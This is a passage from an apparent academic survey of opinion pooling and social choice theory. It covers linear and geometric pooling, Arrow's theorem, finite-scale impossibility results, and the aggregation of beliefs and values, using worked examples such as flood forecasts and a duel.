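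A stronger argument for linear pooling is that it satisfies eventwise independence, which geometric and multiplicative pooling do not. A chair can change a geometric pool by adding a question, as with the minor floods, and this can shift even a probability on which everyone agrees. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give "no rain" 1/2, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses these. Geometric pooling over the three kinds of weather gives "no rain" about 0.51. Geometric pooling therefore lets a chair manipulate the result through the choice of questions but not through the timing of evidence, while linear pooling does the reverse. When there are at least three worlds, only dictatorial pooling functions prevent both kinds of manipulation and preserve unanimity.

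The rival rules also require information that a group may not have. Its members must know whether their evidence is shared or independent to choose between geometric and multiplicative pooling, and multiplicative pooling also requires their priors. A mistake about whether the evidence is shared can lead to a very large error. Suppose ten experts start from 0.5 and all arrive at 0.9. If their evidence is independent, the collective odds should be 9¹⁰ to one, or about 3.5 billion to one. If they have all read the same report, the odds should be 9 to one. Averaging would make the group much too cautious in the first case, while multiplying in the second would make it virtually certain of something that has a one in ten chance of being false.

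Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible on procedural grounds, as a fair way to represent the members, but not as a way to combine their information. That may be too harsh when a group can't tell how its members' evidence overlaps, since it then can't reliably apply the rules Dietrich and List prefer. How accurate each rule's forecasts are in practice is a separate question that can be settled only by checking track records.

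## Does pooling escape Arrow's theorem?

Linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling can all give a group a coherent opinion without letting one member dictate it. Arrow proved that no method can do the same for rankings and also satisfy his other conditions. We can compare his conditions with the axioms for linear pooling to see whether pooling solves the problem he identified or just avoids it.

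| Arrow's condition | Counterpart in pooling |
|---|---|
| The method works for every combination of rankings | The method works for every combination of opinions |
| The result is a ranking | The result is a probability assignment |
| The order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two | The probability of an event depends only on the probabilities each person gives it |
| If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | If everyone gives an event probability zero, so does the group |
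| No member is a dictator | No member has all the weight |

An equal-weight average meets every condition in the right-hand column. The two independence conditions match least well, because Arrow's concerns the order of two options and eventwise independence concerns the probability of one event. Suppose Ada gives no flood, a minor flood and a major flood probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Ben gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average puts no flood (0.3) above a minor flood (0.25). If Ben changes his probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the average for a minor flood rises to 0.4, which puts it first. Ada still thinks no flood is more likely than a minor one, and Ben still thinks the opposite, so Arrow's condition requires the group's order of those two options to stay the same.

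Linear pooling therefore violates Arrow's independence condition if we apply that condition to the ranking of worlds by probability. Pooling needs the probabilities themselves, not just their ranking. If Ada and Ben could report only their rankings, and the group's ranking had to meet Arrow's conditions, his theorem would apply to them.

### Dividing power

A proof of Arrow's theorem shows why aggregating rankings leads to a dictator. Call a set of people decisive if the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the set does and everyone outside it prefers the opposite. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Take any decisive set of two or more people, split it in two, and suppose people hold the three rankings that produced the Condorcet cycle.

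| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the decisive set | abc |
| Second part of the decisive set | bca |
| Everyone else | cab |

Everyone in the decisive set prefers b to c, so the group does too, even though everyone else prefers c to b. The group must also rank a and b. If it ranks b above a, the second part of the set gets its way against everyone else. If it doesn't, a is at least level with b and therefore above c, so the first part, which alone prefers a to c, gets its way. Two further steps, which use the same conditions, show that whichever part gets its way is decisive for every pair of options, and that a single decisive person gets her way even when some of the others agree with her. The division can then continue until only one person is left, and she is the dictator.

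The argument uses the fact that a ranking must be transitive and cover every pair of options. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), which treats a ranking as a network of links between options, derives Arrow's theorem from the same properties.

With probabilities, the two parts can share the power. If the first part is certain of an event and everyone else rules it out, the panel can give it an intermediate probability, such as 0.4. Suppose the panel likewise gives 0.2 to an event when only the second part is certain of it. It then gives 0.6 to an event when both parts are certain of it and everyone else rules it out. These numbers are the parts' weights in linear pooling, and the proof of the linear pooling theorem showed that they add up in this way.

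The dictatorial rules "copy Ada" and "copy Ben" satisfy every condition except non-dictatorship, for both rankings and probabilities. Any weighted average of Ada's and Ben's probability assignments is another probability assignment, so each choice of weights gives a rule between the two dictatorial ones. But no ranking halfway between abc and bca would serve the same purpose.

### Opinions in tenths

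In *Realistic Opinion Aggregation*, Bradley and Wagner (2012) prove that if an allocation problem allows only finitely many values, such as probabilities in tenths or budgets in whole millions, then only dictatorial rules meet three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of opinions, the group's value for each variable must depend only on the members' values for that variable, and the group must preserve unanimous opinions to some minimal extent. Wagner had stated a similar result in 2009, remarking that the set of values is always finite in practice.

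If all probabilities, including the panel's, must be in tenths and there are at least three worlds, eventwise independence and zero preservation imply that the panel's probabilities always match one member's. The proof of the linear theorem still shows that the panel's probability for an event is a sum of contributions, one from each member. Suppose Ada raises her probability for an event from 0 to 0.1 and nobody else changes theirs. The panel's probability must then rise by k tenths, where k is a whole number, possibly 0. Each further tenth from Ada has the same effect, so raising her probability from 0 to 1 raises the panel's by k, which is her weight. Every member's weight is therefore a whole number, and the weights sum to 1, so one member has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0.

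Averaging fails here because it produces numbers that are not on the scale. Suppose Ada assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to no flood, a minor flood and a major flood, and Ben assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The averages are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Rounding them to the nearest tenth, with halves going up, gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 1.1. The engineers' consensus budget has the same problem if they can spend only whole millions. Rounding 3.52, 3.62 and 2.86 million gives 4, 4 and 3 million, for a total of 11 million when the budget is 10 million.

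Wagner and Shattuck (2012), in *An impossibility theorem for allocation aggregation*, specify which sets of values lead to this result when there are at least three variables. The set must contain zero. If it contains a value, it must also contain the total minus that value. If it contains two values whose sum is no more than the total, it must also contain that sum. A finite set meets these requirements only if its values are equally spaced from zero to the total, as tenths and whole millions are.

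Wagner and Shattuck also drop the unanimity condition. Independence then allows only dictatorial rules and constant ones, which give the same answer whatever the members think. A panel working in tenths can always report the town's flood records or always copy Ada, but it cannot give the records a weight of 0.2 and share the rest among its members.

Rankings of three options allow slightly more methods. A strict ranking answers three yes-or-no questions (is a above b, is b above c, and is c above a?), and any combination of answers is possible except three yeses or three noes. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus 2025) describes Elchanan Mossel's result for these questions when Arrow's unanimity condition is dropped. Either the group's answers all depend on one person, or the method fixes some answers in advance so that a cycle cannot occur. For example, the town could always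 put moving the houses last and hold a majority vote between the sea wall and waiting. This method has no dictator and never produces a cycle, but it puts moving the houses last even when everyone prefers it.

### Finer scales and repaired averages

One response is to give up independence and adjust the averages until they sum to one. In *Numerical Judgment Aggregation*, Smits (2025) calls an operation that puts a result back into the required format a "repair", and studies which axioms such operations preserve. For example, the panel could round each average down to one decimal place and give the missing tenth to the world whose average fell most, breaking ties in favor of the world listed first.

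| | No flood | Minor flood | Major flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, on both days | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ben, Monday | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average, Monday | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Panel, Monday | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben, Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average, Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Panel, Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Ada gives a minor flood a probability of 0.3 and Ben gives it 0.4 on both days, yet the panel's probability for it rises from 0.3 to 0.4 because Ben changed his probabilities for the other two worlds. Wagner and Shattuck have doubts about independence, which they call a "radically anti-holistic stricture", so they may not consider this a great loss.

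The panel could also ask for finer reports. If it works in hundredths, it can state 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 exactly. The problem remains, because the theorem holds for every finite scale. For example, the averages of the opinions (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) round to a total of 1.01. But a finer scale makes the violations of independence smaller. A repaired average is always one of the two values on the scale next to the true average, so a panel that works in thousandths violates independence by at most 0.001. A chair could exploit this only if the probability were extremely close to the point at which the town changes its decision.

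A third response is to let the panel use a finer scale than its members. If two engineers give their opinions in tenths, the panel can report in twentieths, and the equal-weight average will always be on its scale. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the members and the group to use the same values. This requirement seems strange for a panel that pools once and reports to the mayor. It makes more sense in Lehrer and Wagner's method, where the results of each round become the members' opinions in the next. Ada, Ben and Cleo started with opinions and weights in tenths. Their opinions were in hundredths after one round and thousandths after two, and were converging on 37/70, which has no finite decimal expansion.

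If members and the group may use any fraction from 0 to 1 as a probability, and the weights are fractions too, every weighted average is also a fraction, and the panel can share power as it likes. Linear pooling therefore needs infinitely many possible values, but not irrational numbers.

Bradley and Wagner's theorem shows that whether weighted averaging is possible depends on the scale, and that people who must all use round numbers cannot satisfy the axioms exactly by averaging. It gives much less reason to fear a dictatorship. If a panel's rounded averages violate the axioms by a thousandth, that is not a good reason to give Ada all the weight.

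### One theorem for votes and probabilities

A committee that answers only yes or no uses the coarsest possible scale, 0 and 1. Smits describes the "doctrinal paradox", in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another. Suppose three engineers predict whether the sea wall and the pumps will fail.

| | Will the wall fail? | Will the pumps fail? | Will both fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
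| Engineer 1 | yes | no | no |
| Engineer 2 | no | yes | no |
| Engineer 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These probabilities are coherent. Someone would hold them if they thought it equally likely that only the wall will fail, that only the pumps will fail and that both will. The contradiction appears only when the committee turns each number into a yes or a no. Combining yes-or-no answers is called judgement aggregation, and it has its own version of Arrow's theorem.

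Herzberg (2015), in *Universal algebra for general aggregation theory*, aims to derive both that theorem and the theorem on linear pooling from one result. People assign each proposition a value from some set, which may be just 0 and 1, or all the numbers between them. The method must use the same formula f for every proposition and must reject whatever everyone rejects. If there are enough connected propositions, Herzberg proves that f has to preserve the logical structure of the values. In particular, for any lists x and y of the members' values,

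f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y),

where ⊕ means adding two numbers and replacing any result above 1 with 1. Applied to a list, it works member by member. Herzberg concludes that f must be dictatorial if the only values are 0 and 1, and that it must be a weighted average if all numbers from 0 to 1 are allowed.

The first conclusion is correct, but the theorem as stated doesn't allow the averages in the second. Suppose Ada is certain of two propositions and Ben rejects both, so that x and y are both (1, 0). Then x ⊕ y is also (1, 0), because Ada's 1 + 1 is capped at 1. With equal weights, the left side of the equation is 1/2, but the right side is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The same calculation rules out any weight w strictly between 0 and 1, since w would have to equal either 2w or 1. So a formula that satisfies the equation for all lists must be dictatorial, even when members can use every number from 0 to 1.

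The trouble comes from the cap at 1, which is taken from a logic of degrees of truth. In that logic, the values of two propositions determine the value of "one or the other", but the probabilities of two events don't determine the probability that at least one occurs. Two events with probability 1/2 may be the same event, in which case the probability that at least one occurs is still 1/2.

Herzberg's derivation of linear pooling can be repaired by requiring the equation only when no member's two values add up to more than 1, as with events that exclude each other. The cap then never applies, and the condition becomes f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Together with the requirement that the group accept whatever everyone is certain of, this condition implies all of the results. Each member has a weight, and the weights sum to one. If the only values are 0 and 1, each weight must be 0 or 1, so one member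 is a dictator. The same is true if the values are limited to multiples of one tenth. If every number from 0 to 1 is available, any weights that sum to one are possible.

### The probability that one option is better

The probabilities so far have been about floods, but Arrow's theorem is about preferences. Dietrich and List connect the two by assigning probabilities to events of the form "x is better than y". Each possible world is then a ranking of the options, and the event "x is better than y" is the set of rankings that place x above y.

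Suppose one of the town's three experts is certain of the ranking abc, another of bca and the third of cab, where a is the sea wall, b is moving the houses and c is waiting. With equal weights, the pool gives each ranking a probability of 1/3.

| Event | Rankings in which it is true | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| a is better than b | abc and cab | 2/3 |
| b is better than c | abc and bca | 2/3 |
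| c is better than a | bca and cab | 2/3 |

These numbers are coherent because they all come from one probability assignment to rankings. A cycle appears only if the group turns them into yes-or-no judgments, for example by accepting every statement with a probability above 1/2. Since each probability is 2/3, the group then accepts that a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. When everyone is certain, the average probability of a comparison equals the share of people who agree with it, so this rule is majority voting and must produce the same cycle.

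A single person could have the same problem. If the mayor thought the three rankings equally likely and believed whatever she considered more likely than not, her beliefs would also form a cycle. So pooling moves the problem to a later step, in which the group turns probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) concerns impossibility results for groups that go directly from their members' probabilities to yes-or-no beliefs.

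The group can prevent cycles among three options by accepting only comparisons with a probability above 2/3. Any ranking makes at most two of the table's three events true, so their probabilities sum to at most 2 and can't all exceed 2/3. But the experts would then accept nothing, and the mayor would have no advice. The accepted comparisons may also fail to be transitive. If the group assigns a probability of 0.8 to both "a is better than b" and "b is better than c", it could assign as little as 0.6 to "a is better than c", and so accept the first two statements but not the third. Alternatively, the group could adopt the most probable ranking, which avoids both problems, but its view of a and b would depend on where people place c.

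It also matters which events the group considers. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017), Dietrich and List drop the assumption that a group must pool opinions on every combination of events. For some lists of events, independence and a unanimity condition still require linear pooling. For a larger class of lists, these conditions require only that the group use the same function for every event, and that function need not be an average. For instance, a group that considers only the pairwise comparisons of three options could report a probability of 1/2 for any comparison unless all its members are certain of the same answer. These reports always fit some probability assignment to the rankings, and no member is a dictator, but the reports contain very little information.

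The phrase "is better than" also needs a factual meaning. If it means "will cost the town less over fifty years", the experts can have evidence about it, and a probability of 2/3 may be a reasonable estimate. If it only means "is what I want", expert 1 isn't reporting a belief that expert 2 could correct, and 2/3 is a vote share.

### Deleting an option

People sometimes treat such shares as if they were opinions. Suppose two residents each divide one unit of support among the three options, and the town averages their shares.

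| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Resident 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.265 | 0.425 |
| Resident 1, without c | 0.25 | 0.75 | – |
| Resident 2, without c | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Average, without c | 0.425 | 0.575 | – |

With all three options available, a is ahead of b. If waiting (c) turns out to be illegal and the town rescales each resident's remaining shares to sum to one, b leads by 0.575 to 0.425. The order reverses even though resident 1 still supports b three times as strongly as a, and resident 2 still supports a 1.5 times as strongly as b.

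Linear pooling still satisfies eventwise independence here, because the residents' numbers for a and b changed when the town rescaled them. But under averaging, a third option can still affect the group's choice between two others. Resident 1 had put 0.80 on c, which left only 0.20 to influence the order of a and b. Once c is gone, her numbers for a and b add up to 1, so she has more influence on their order.

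Geometric pooling avoids the reversal. With all three options, it gives a, b and c about 0.28, 0.39 and 0.33, and without c it gives a and b about 0.41 and 0.59. In both cases b gets √2 times as much as a. Rescaling multiplies a resident's shares for a and b by the same number, which cancels out in the ratio of their pooled shares. Geometric pooling fails eventwise independence, so each of these rules satisfies a form of independence that the other violates.

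Which form matters depends on what the numbers represent. If they are beliefs about which option will prove cheapest, and the residents learn that it isn't c, then rescaling is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the reversal is an instance of linear pooling's failure to be externally Bayesian. Raiffa's adjustment removes the reversal. Resident 1 gave "not c" a probability of 0.20 and resident 2 gave it 0.95, so their new weights are about 0.17 and 0.83, and a leads again with 0.54. The change in weights is reasonable because resident 2 made the better prediction. But if the numbers measure support, the removal of c is no evidence of who has better judgement. Resident 1 has lost her favourite option, and there is no good reason to cut her weight as well.

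### Whether the common scale compares people

Averaging works without a dictator partly because each person's probabilities sum to one. Arrow refused to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and giving everyone the same total might seem to make that comparison implicitly.

Probabilities have the same scale for everyone. A probability of 1 means certainty whoever holds it, and multiplying all of a person's probabilities by ten would not express the same opinion in different units, because the results would no longer be probabilities. Ada and Ben can therefore average their estimates without deciding whose concerns matter more. They do have to decide how much each other's judgement should count, but that is a question about competence or fairness, and they make their answer explicit in the weights.

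For preferences, the total that each person's utilities must sum to is a convention, and a different convention can change the result. Suppose Ada's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 6 and 4. If we rescale each person's utilities to sum to one, the averages are 0.45 for a and 0.35 for b, so a wins. If we rescale them so that each person's best option gets 1, the averages are 0.5 for a and 0.55 for b, so b wins. Both scalings represent the same preferences. To choose between them, the group has to decide what makes Ada's satisfaction equal to Ben's, and a group that simply requires utilities to sum to one has made that decision without giving a reason for it.

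This also explains a result that seems to conflict with Sen's finding that cardinal utilities alone don't remove Arrow's impossibility. According to Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), Keeney used axioms very similar to Arrow's and showed that a weighted sum of individual utilities satisfies them all. But the group must set the weights for particular units of utility, and in doing so it compares utilities between people.

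### When probabilities avoid the theorem

Park and colleagues are therefore right that a group can avoid Arrow's theorem by submitting probabilities, if the probabilities express beliefs about the same facts and the group can use the pooled numbers as they are. A council whose members share a utility function, as Stone assumed, can use them this way because ranking the options by expected utility can't produce a cycle. If the probabilities must be round numbers, no pooling method can satisfy the axioms exactly, but a fine enough scale keeps the violations negligible.

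The claim that pooling escapes Arrow's theorem fails if a group turns its pooled probabilities into a ranking by accepting each comparison with a probability above 1/2, because the group is then using majority voting again. The claim is weakest when the numbers are really shares of support for the options. Averaging them produces a coherent result without a dictator, but it treats one unit of support as worth the same to everybody, which is the kind of comparison Arrow thought had no meaning.

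## Groups that disagree about values as well as facts

Stone's council could decide by averaging probabilities because its members all agreed on how bad a flood would be. Suppose they disagree about that as well as about how likely a flood is. Averaging their utilities along with their probabilities, the obvious extension of Stone's method, can lead the council to reject an option that every member prefers, even if the members have found a common unit for their utilities.

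### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied the easier case, in which people have different values but agree about the probabilities. The options are lotteries with known probabilities, such as bets on a fair die. Harsanyi assumed that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does too. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

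By Pareto indifference, the group's expected utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities for it. If a fair coin toss decides which of two lotteries the group gets, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between that member's expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same is true of the group's. So the formula that turns the members' expected utilities into the group's must preserve halfway points, which makes it linear.

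This excludes some attractive rules, such as valuing an option by the expected utility of the group's worst-off member. Suppose option a gives Ada a utility of 1 and Ben 0, and option b does the reverse. The rule values each option at 0 but a coin toss between them at 0.5, because the toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. Nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer a toss between two options to both of them. Stronger unanimity conditions guarantee that the weights are positive, but they don't determine their size.

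### A duel that both men want

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up values, and the theorem on linear pooling supports averaging beliefs. An example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows what can happen when a group does both. Two gentlemen, here called Hugh and Miles, have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back out, but if they fight, the loser will die.

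| | Hugh wins | No duel | Miles wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's utility | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Miles's utility | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, and each puts his own chance at 85% or more. At 85%, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for each man, so both prefer it to no duel. Hugh wants the duel because he believes he will win and thinks this would be a good result. Miles rejects both that belief and that value, and Hugh likewise rejects the belief and value behind Miles's preference.

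Pooling the two men's beliefs with equal weights gives each a 50% chance of winning. The average of their utilities for a duel is −2 whoever wins, so the pooled decision is not to fight. But the average of their expected utilities is 0.1, which favours the duel. The two calculations always agreed in Stone's council only because its members shared a utility function.

### The impossibility results

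Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that replacing the averages with another formula would not help. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to pick an option when everyone prefers another (Pareto optimality). Under these conditions, the only way to pool beliefs is to copy one person's.

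The duel shows why. Harsanyi's theorem covers choices with agreed chances, so suppose the group's utility is a weighted sum of the two men's utilities, and the group gives Hugh an 84% chance of winning, just below his own estimate of 85%. If losing has a utility of −5.5 instead of −5, both men still want to fight, since each expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.15 × 5.5 = 0.025. But at the group's probability, Hugh's expected utility is 0.84 − 0.16 × 5.5 = −0.04, and Miles's is 0.16 − 0.84 × 5.5 = −4.46. Both are negative, so the group rejects the duel whatever weights it uses.

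For any probability strictly between the two men's, some cost of losing has the same effect. The group therefore has to adopt one man's probability. If it adopts Hugh's 85%, his expected utility is 0.025 and Miles's is about −4.53, so the group backs the duel only if Hugh's utility gets more than 99% of the weight. The required weight approaches 100% as the cost of losing approaches 5.67, at which both men would become indifferent.

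Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that the group pools beliefs and values separately. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped this assumption and considered a single group whose members have fixed beliefs and values. The group could even choose its probabilities based on what its members want. Mongin required only that the group's preferences, like its members', obey Savage's axioms of rational choice, which means that the group has some probability assignment and some utility function. Savage's axioms also imply that people can divide any event they think possible into less probable ones, which provides enough different bets to replace changes in how bad it is to lose.

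The result depends on the unanimity condition and on how much the members differ. Probability assignments are affinely independent if none of them is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, and a similar definition applies to utility functions. According to a working-paper version by Mongin (1993), if either the beliefs or the utilities are independent, Pareto indifference leads to some form of dictatorship. Weak Pareto, which concerns options that everyone strictly prefers, also does so if there is some minimal agreement among the members. Metschl explains in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* that the group takes on one person's utilities when beliefs are independent, and one person's beliefs when utilities are independent.

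Strong Pareto also requires the group to prefer an option when some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. Under the same assumptions, no group preference satisfies this condition unless the members have identical utilities or identical probabilities. Stone and Harsanyi had already solved those two cases.

Mongin notes that other solutions may exist when independence fails. Suppose Hugh and Miles are joined by a friend of Hugh's who shares his utilities but expects Miles to win, and by a friend of Miles's who shares his utilities but expects Hugh to win. The duel has an expected utility of 0.1 for each duellist and −4.1 for each friend. The average is −2, the same as the group gets by pooling beliefs and utilities separately. The two calculations agree for any option because every combination of the two beliefs and the two utility functions is equally represented, so separate pooling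 respects every unanimous preference. But this balance is easily upset, and a general procedure can't rely on it.

### When unanimity is spurious

One response is that the group should not always follow a unanimous preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country that could get a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The rest value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious because people want the bridge for conflicting reasons.

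He argues that anyone who decides for a group needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preferences are not reasons in themselves. The decider's reasons must come from people's reasons for their preferences, which conflict in this case. The agreement therefore supports neither building the bridge nor rejecting it.

Gilboa and colleagues are similarly careful about the duel, claiming only that the two men's agreement doesn't justify it, not that society should forbid it. In a draft of their paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) add an example without a conflict of interest. Mary likes coffee and chooses the cup that she thinks contains it. Everybody else is sure that it contains tea, and doesn't care which cup she takes. Under strong Pareto, society must prefer that she take that cup, even though everyone else expects it to disappoint her.

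Their alternative is a restricted Pareto condition. They call an option a lottery if all members agree on the probabilities of its possible outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries in this sense, the group must be too. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, when members and group all maximise expected utility and events are finely divisible, the condition holds exactly when

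P₀ = v₁P₁ + ... + vₙPₙ and u₀ = w₁u₁ + ... + wₙuₙ,

up to a constant in the utility. Here P₀ and u₀ are the group's probability assignment and utility function, and the weights v₁, ..., vₙ on beliefs sum to one. The weights on utilities can be quite different. Further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights or a dictator.

The sum of utilities comes from Harsanyi's theorem. The requirement that the group average its members' beliefs is more surprising, since the condition applies only where they agree. If everyone gives an event E a probability of 1/2, they are all indifferent between a prize if E happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives E a probability of 1/2.

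Suppose Ada gives two events, E and F, a probability of 0.2 each, and Ben gives them 0.6 each, but the group gives E 0.5 and F 0.3. Because events are finely divisible, there is a third event whose probability is halfway between those of E and "not F" for Ada, Ben and the group alike. For Ada this is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, and for Ben (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5. For the group it is (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6, but the group must give an event 0.5 when all its members do. So the group must give E and F the same probability. Gilboa and colleagues have in effect derived eventwise independence, which the earlier theorem on linear pooling took as an axiom. A further argument about mixtures shows that the formula is linear.

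The theorem leaves open how to compare different people's utilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives axioms whose only solution is to average the beliefs and add up the utilities after rescaling each person's to the same range, such as 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. This settles how to compare utilities, but someone who thinks Ada has more at stake than Ben will want to reject one of the axioms.

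### Agreement that hides information

A group should sometimes reject a probability on which its members agree, as with the climate experts who had each seen separate evidence. Mongin gives an extreme example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. One ball in ten is white, and the question is whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball gives this a probability of 0.1, because the total is even only if the other ball is white too. If both people report 0.1, an observer who knows the set-up can conclude that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

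Mongin had considered counting a unanimous preference only when people also agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. This would avoid the impossibility, but he rejected it because of the urn example. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which can force a group to adopt a preference that all its members would abandon if they pooled their private information. Anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool that information. The objection no longer applies if the members first tell one another their probabilities and revise them. In the urn example, both members would then raise their probabilities from 0.1 to 1.

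A different objection is that conflicting values can also produce spurious agreement. In another version of Mongin's bridge story, everybody knows that the bridge will make the poor more comfortable and destroy the old way of life. Cynics want only the destruction and sentimentalists want only the comfort, but both groups support the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks their agreement doesn't count either. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trade that results from different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong. They distrust trade based on incompatible beliefs, because somebody may be mistaken. Their test seems better, since Mongin's stricter one would also cast doubt on ordinary bargains in which each side gives up something the other values more.

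### Keeping the Pareto condition

The other response is to respect every unanimous preference and accept that the group will not behave like a rational individual. Sen remarked that "the rejection of the Pareto principle cannot be a source of great joy". Metschl points out that people might insist on their unanimous choice even after learning that they had made it for different reasons. Mongin concedes that an argument is needed to show that whoever decides for a group must follow the same axioms as its members.

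This response also has a practical justification. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin describes an insurer who asks a panel which of several new policies to sell but doesn't know how to elicit the experts' probabilities. The insurer has only their preferences, so he can't pool their beliefs separately from their values.

A group can satisfy the Pareto condition by adding up its members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs. For Hugh and Miles the total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the group chooses the duel. But the group's total utility is 1 − 5 = −4 if Hugh wins, and the same if Miles wins, compared with 0 for no duel. The group therefore chooses to fight while judging that fighting will turn out worse whoever wins. This is a serious drawback, since the men agree on the duel only because each is confident that the other will die.

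The total can still be written as a kind of expected utility if the value of an outcome may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. In the world where Hugh would win, the group multiplies Hugh's gain of 1 by his probability of 0.85, then subtracts Miles's loss of 5 multiplied by Miles's probability of 0.15, which gives 0.1. Miles's death counts for only 0.75 because he thought it unlikely. Mongin shows that letting values vary freely with circumstances removes the impossibility but leaves the group's probabilities undetermined, so the group still has no pooled opinion. When Mongin adds enough structure to determine the probabilities, impossibility results return under stronger technical assumptions.

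A group can also hold a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group's set contains only weighted averages of its members' beliefs, so its uncertainty does not go beyond their disagreement. If members hold sets too, conflicts with the Pareto condition can remain. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a group can take everyone's tastes into account only if all the members' sets share at least one probability assignment. The 2025 paper proves that, under a different version of the Pareto principle, even identical sets are not enough.

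### Narrower unanimity conditions

Several proposals fall between following every unanimous preference and counting only those that involve agreed probabilities. As Metschl explains, Isaac Levi suggested that a group should follow a unanimous preference if it is robust, meaning that each member would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. The duel fails this test, since Hugh's expected utility at Miles's probabilities is −4.1. The no-betting condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler is weaker. Besides unanimity, it requires only that everyone would prefer the option under some shared belief. The duel fails this test too, because Hugh would prefer it only if his chance of winning were above 5/6, and Miles only if Hugh's chance were below 1/6.

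The two conditions can give different results, as in this example of a flood barrier. Suppose a flood would cost Ada 100 and the barrier would cost her 25, while a flood would cost Ben 1,000 and the barrier would cost him 500. Ada puts the probability of a flood at 0.3 and Ben puts it at 0.6, so both want to build. Ben's preference is not robust, because at Ada's 0.3 his expected loss without the barrier would be only 300, less than the 500 he would pay for it. But if both put the probability at 0.6, both would want to build, so their agreement passes the no-betting test.

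Separate pooling with equal weights gives a flood a probability of 0.45 and an average cost of 550, for an expected loss of 247.5. The barrier's average cost is 262.5, so the group decides not to build. The no-betting condition therefore still conflicts with separate pooling, although it excludes the duel. Levi's condition does not conflict with it, because if each member prefers an option at every member's probabilities, each also prefers it at any average of them, and so does a group that adds up their utilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* uses a related condition, which counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and shows that it is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately.

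## Is an average of opinions a rational consensus?

Ada began with a probability of 0.2 that a storm would overtop the sea wall, and Lehrer and Wagner's method raised it to 0.529. Lehrer and Wagner claim that she ought to believe the new figure because her own respect for Ben and Cleo commits her to it. If they are wrong, the panel can still send 0.529 to the mayor as a compromise, but Ada has no reason to change her mind.

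In 1985, the journal *Synthese* published papers on the theory by Lehrer, Wagner and several critics. According to Martini and colleagues, two of the critics, Loewer and Laddaga, objected that respecting other people's views doesn't make weighted averaging the correct way to take them into account. Ada could, for example, use the same respect weights in geometric pooling. Her first revision would then be 0.40 instead of 0.41, and the three engineers would eventually agree on 0.533 instead of 0.529.

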